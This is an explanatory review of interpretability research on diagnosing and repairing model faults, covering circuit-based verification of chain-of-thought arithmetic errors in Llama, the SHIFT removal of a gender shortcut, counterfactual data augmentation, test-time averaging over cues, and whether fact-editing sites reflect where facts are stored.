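In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to move from detecting errors to repairing them in Llama 3.1 8B. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), first replaces the model's MLP blocks with *transcoders*. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a block's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. Each transcoder has a dictionary of 131,072 features, at most 128 of which are active at any token. This sparsity makes it easier to work out what each active feature represents.

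For each step in a chain of thought, the researchers then build an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely output tokens, and its edges estimate how much each node contributed to later ones. They trace these contributions backwards from the output and keep the most influential nodes and edges. A classifier then predicts whether the step is wrong using only summary figures, such as how many features are active in each layer, how strongly they are active and how densely the graph is connected. It is given no information about what the features mean.

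The model solved Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For the two kinds of expression, the researchers kept a step only if a program and a larger language model agreed on whether it was correct. For GSM8K they relied on the larger model. They discarded everything after the first error in a chain, since a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong steps:

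| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| best competing method | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| CRV trained on the same task | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| CRV trained on Boolean only | – | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| CRV trained on arithmetic only | 0.616 | – | 0.570 |
| CRV trained on GSM8K only | 0.458 | 0.551 | – |
| CRV trained on all three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

CRV clearly beat both methods that used only the model's output scores and probes on the model's activations. But only 1.2 per cent of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and at the threshold that catches 95 per cent of the errors, the classifier also flags 37 per cent of the correct steps. About 97 of every 100 flagged steps would therefore be correct.

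The classifier transferred poorly between tasks, and twice it did worse than chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the graph. Anyone using the method would therefore need labelled errors of the kind they want to catch.

The classifier's accuracy, like a probe's, is correlational evidence. The graph describes the last token of a finished step, when the model has already written the wrong number, so part of the pattern could be a reaction to the error. It can't all be a reaction, because graphs from just before the step still predicted arithmetic errors with an AUROC of 0.860. But those earlier graphs might only reflect how hard the step is. Hard steps go wrong more often, so a classifier that recognised hard steps would score well without detecting the cause of any error.

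### Switching off a multiplication

The causal evidence comes from individual cases. In one, the model had to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)). It correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied by 7 when it should have added 7 first, writing 7 * 14 = 98 and ending with 98 + 7 = 105.

The classifier flagged the multiplication, mainly because of an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers traced this to a single feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to the point of failure and set the feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21, followed by 7 * 21 = 147, which is correct.

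In a second case, the intervention strengthened a feature instead. For (-(5+(4*9))), the model reached 41 and then computed −1 − 41 = −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature just before this step led the model to compute −1 * 41 = −41, which is correct.

These interventions show that the features can change the model's next step, but they are weaker evidence about why the model went wrong. In the first case, the feature is in the last layer, where the model has little left to compute before it picks its next word. Setting the feature to zero may only have made "Multiply" less likely, so that the model picked "Add" instead. Forbidding the word "Multiply" at that point might have worked just as well, without explaining the error.

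Zhao and colleagues also made both repairs in the modified model, whose transcoders only approximate the original MLP blocks, so the original Llama may make the same mistake for a different reason. The researchers could check this by subtracting the feature's contribution from the original block's output and seeing whether the original model also starts to apply the order of operations correctly. They call the repair a proof of concept and report two successes, but no success rate.

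*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used attribution graphs to study Llama-3 8B as it answered questions from retrieved documents, some of them irrelevant. When the model was wrong, its early layers had combined the question's words with one another less and had drawn more on the documents. The researchers therefore increased attention within the question by 50 per cent in the early layers and halved attention to the documents. In later layers they also strengthened the question's influence on the answer. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent, a net gain of about 34 correct answers.

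The repair is large enough to be useful, but it only modestly supports the diagnosis. The researchers compared the altered model only with the unaltered one, on the same questions they had used to reach the diagnosis. Paying more attention to the question may help the model handle distracting documents in general, whether or not too little attention caused these errors.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

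An older repair gives stronger evidence, because its designers tested it on cases where the shortcut and the valid reason lead to different answers. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession.

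The researchers found a circuit of 67 sparse-autoencoder features behind the classifier's decisions and inspected each one. They judged 55 irrelevant to the task, such as features that promote words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. This procedure, which they called SHIFT, doesn't require labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, or even knowing in advance that gender is the problem.

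The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender 50 per cent of the time.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
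| 55 features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed, chosen by inspection (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The row for neurons is a control, showing that removing 55 units of the network isn't enough by itself, even with the help of labels. The retrained classifier provides stronger evidence. It was trained on the original biographies, in which gender predicts profession perfectly, so it could have picked up gender again from whatever remained. It hardly did, which suggests that the 55 features had carried most of the gender information it could use.

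Later researchers improved SHIFT on the same collection of biographies. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) removed more of the reliance on gender with sparse autoencoders specialised for the subject matter, though it used labels instead of human judgement to choose which features to remove. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's accuracy with fewer features and much less computing time. These results show that the repair can be faster and more thorough, but not that it works for a shortcut that is harder to recognise than gender.

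### Training on edited examples

Another way to repair a shortcut is to change the training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise film reviews and sentence pairs, changing only what was needed to make a different answer correct. The edited examples went into the training data, whereas contrast sets use similar edits for testing.

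In the original reviews, "romantic" predicted a positive verdict and "horror" a negative one. The workers had no reason to change a film's genre when they reversed the verdict, so in the combined data each word appeared with both verdicts and was no longer a useful cue. The researchers compared BERT models trained on 3,400 original reviews with models trained on the same number of reviews, half of them edited. Including the edited reviews raised accuracy on other edited reviews from 86.1 to 95.1 per cent and lowered it on original ones from 90.2 to 88.5 per cent. It also raised accuracy by about 4 to 5 points on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews.

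For sentence pairs, the edits pair the same sentence B with several versions of sentence A, each with a different right answer, so a rule that ignores A cannot get them all right. A small network given only sentence B scored 60.2 per cent on ordinary pairs after training on original data, but 44.0 per cent after training on the same amount of data that included edits. Always giving the most common answer would score 34.7 per cent.

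The benefits of training on counterfactual edits depend on which edits people make. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on sentence pairs with one type of edit and tested it on that type and others. Training on inserted words raised accuracy on further insertions from 74.9 to 79.3 per cent, but lowered accuracy on negation edits from 69.3 to 55.0 per cent. If every edit changes a verb, for example "eating" to "drinking", the model can rely on verbs alone and may never learn that changing "two children" to "three children" also matters.

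The edits can even strengthen the shortcuts they were supposed to remove. Joshi and He found that this happened with both the negation and the word-overlap shortcuts, because the workers' edits were too similar. Greater variety helps; in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022), looser edits written by a language model improved sentiment classifiers more than careful manual edits did in some settings.

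Correcting a fault through training is poor evidence for the diagnosis unless the model is also tested on kinds of edits it wasn't trained on. Higher accuracy on the kinds of edits used in training may mean that the model has swapped one shortcut for another.

### Averaging the shortcut away

Someone who can't retrain a model can still stop a known cue from influencing its answers. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* by running the model on several edited copies of each input. Their method, CTTA, requires the user to know the shortcut already, for instance from the input tests described earlier.

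In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the user adds an opinion. CTTA makes one copy of the input for each possible opinion s ("correct", "incorrect" or "unsure") and takes a weighted average:

prediction = Σ wₛ · P(correct | input with the opinion set to s)

Suppose the three copies give 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights the prediction is 0.6, whichever opinion the user actually expressed.

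Matton and colleagues prove that, among all predictors whose error stays the same however the link between cue and answer changes, the one with the lowest expected error is always an average of this kind. The proof assumes that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly, that the edits change only the cue, and that the cue is unrelated to the rest of the text once we know the right answer.

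The best weight for each value of the cue is its share among training examples with the same relevant content. The model's answers don't reveal this share. Take a biography that fits a paralegal and an attorney equally well, and two possible training sets with 80 such biographies each:

| | Training set 1 | Training set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| women | 45 paralegals, 15 attorneys | 15 paralegals, 5 attorneys |
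| men | 5 paralegals, 15 attorneys | 15 paralegals, 45 attorneys |
| model's probability of "paralegal" for a woman | 75% | 75% |
| model's probability of "paralegal" for a man | 25% | 25% |
| best prediction without gender | 62.5% | 37.5% |

Women make up three quarters of the first set and one quarter of the second, so the version about a woman should get a weight of 0.75 for the first set and 0.25 for the second. But a model trained on either set gives exactly the same two answers.

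Equal weights would give 50 per cent in both cases, which is the wrong probability. But Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights still rank inputs in the right order. Changing the cue shifts the log-odds of the model's answer by the same amount for every input, so an input with stronger valid evidence gets a higher score in every edited version, and therefore in the average. So fixed weights reach the same AUROC as the best predictor, even if their probabilities are wrong.

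A language model can sometimes estimate the right weights, because it also assigns a probability to the text itself. If it learned that texts about female paralegals are common, it will give the version with a woman a higher probability. This only works if the model has learned how common such texts were in the training data, and if the edits don't make one version read less naturally than another. A variant called Select-CTTA runs three checks for such problems without using labels, and uses equal weights if any check fails.

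The researchers tested six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data where the usual link between cue and answer was reversed. Models trained on both texts and labels with a strong shortcut had an average AUROC of 0.271 for telling paralegals from attorneys. Select-CTTA raised this to 0.930, close to the 0.938 achieved by training on balanced data. For maths solutions, it raised the AUROC of models without such training from 0.113 to 0.609.

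The last figure shows that a correction can remove a shortcut without repairing the reasoning. An AUROC of 0.113 means that the user's opinion was overriding nearly everything else. With the opinion averaged out, the models did only a little better than guessing, so they had little ability to judge the solutions in the first place. Averaging also does not show where in the network the opinion had its effect, because it would cancel that effect wherever it arose.

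### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Repairs inside a network seem to give more information about a fault's location, since a site may be responsible for the faulty behaviour if changing it corrects that behaviour. Meng and colleagues, who located facts in GPT models by restoring activations, also developed an editing method, ROME. It alters the weights of one MLP block so that the model completes a statement differently, for example by locating a Madrid university in Sweden.

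Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether these edits work best where the facts seem to be. For 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they measured how much restoring each layer recovered the right answer and how well ROME worked when applied there. They scored an edit by

rewrite score = (new probability of the target − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

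At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, edits worked slightly worse on facts with more of their information in that layer (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the location of the fact raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for location to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all combinations, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and location never added more than 3.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that knowing where a fact is stored doesn't help much in deciding where to edit it, at least for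 short factual statements in models of this size.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in others. They don't conclude that the original localisation was wrong. Restoring activations tests where the model carries a fact on its way to the answer, while editing tests where a change can alter the answer, which may be possible in many places.

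The same problem affects edits to activations. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated an experiment that had used probes to pick out 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as carrying information about truthfulness. Adding a fixed direction to the output of these heads made the model's answers more truthful. Doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, so the chosen heads seemed special.

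Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as training with no restriction on the heads, but so did editing many of the random ones. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, 5 were each enough on their own, and none of the 5 had stood out in the probes. So the first comparison had mainly shown that the simple edit suited some heads better than others.

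This result casts the most doubt on optimised edits, because optimisation can create a new behaviour at a site that played no part in the old one, or exploit a hidden pathway. Setting a single feature to zero leaves much less room for this, but it can still suppress a symptom, as it may have done in the arithmetic case.

### Controls for a repair

The arithmetic repair is a convenient case for working out which controls are needed, since the task is simple and errors are plentiful. One control is to repeat the intervention on random active features, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. At most 128 features are active in a layer at each token, so the researchers could try every other active feature in the last layer with at most 127 more runs. If many of them also restored the right order, the repair would provide little evidence about multiplication. When the edit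 is learned, the random sites need as much optimisation as the chosen site, or the comparison will repeat the mistake in the first truthfulness experiment.

The repair should also work on unseen cases of the same fault. The arithmetic data contain roughly 1,900 wrong steps. Some must be slips in addition or subtraction, but the researchers could collect the ones where the model multiplied too early, choose the feature and the size of the change in advance, and count how many of these errors the change corrects. A feature that corrects most of them is a much better candidate for the cause than one found by examining the single error it corrects.

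The repair should also be tested on cases it shouldn't change. In ((7*(5+9))+7), the model also starts with 5 + 9 = 14, but multiplying is the right next step. If setting the feature to zero makes the model add here too, the intervention has suppressed multiplication rather than restored the order of operations. Testing on unrelated tasks, such as word problems or ordinary text, would show whether it does wider damage. Researchers who edit facts in models run a similar check when they change a fact about Paris and make sure the model's answers about Marseille stay the same.

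A repair that fails these tests doesn't necessarily refute the diagnosis. Self-repair may offset the change, or a second component may independently cause the same error. This is another reason why a count of successes over many cases is more informative than any single result.

A repair could pass every test and still correct only the last step in a series of errors. If the model multiplies too soon because an early layer misrepresents the parentheses, the multiplication feature passes the mistake on but doesn't cause it. The attribution graph suggests which earlier nodes activated the feature, and the researchers could intervene on those instead. Correcting the true source should lower the feature's activation in (7*((5+9)+7)) without any direct change to the feature, and leave it high in ((7*(5+9))+7).
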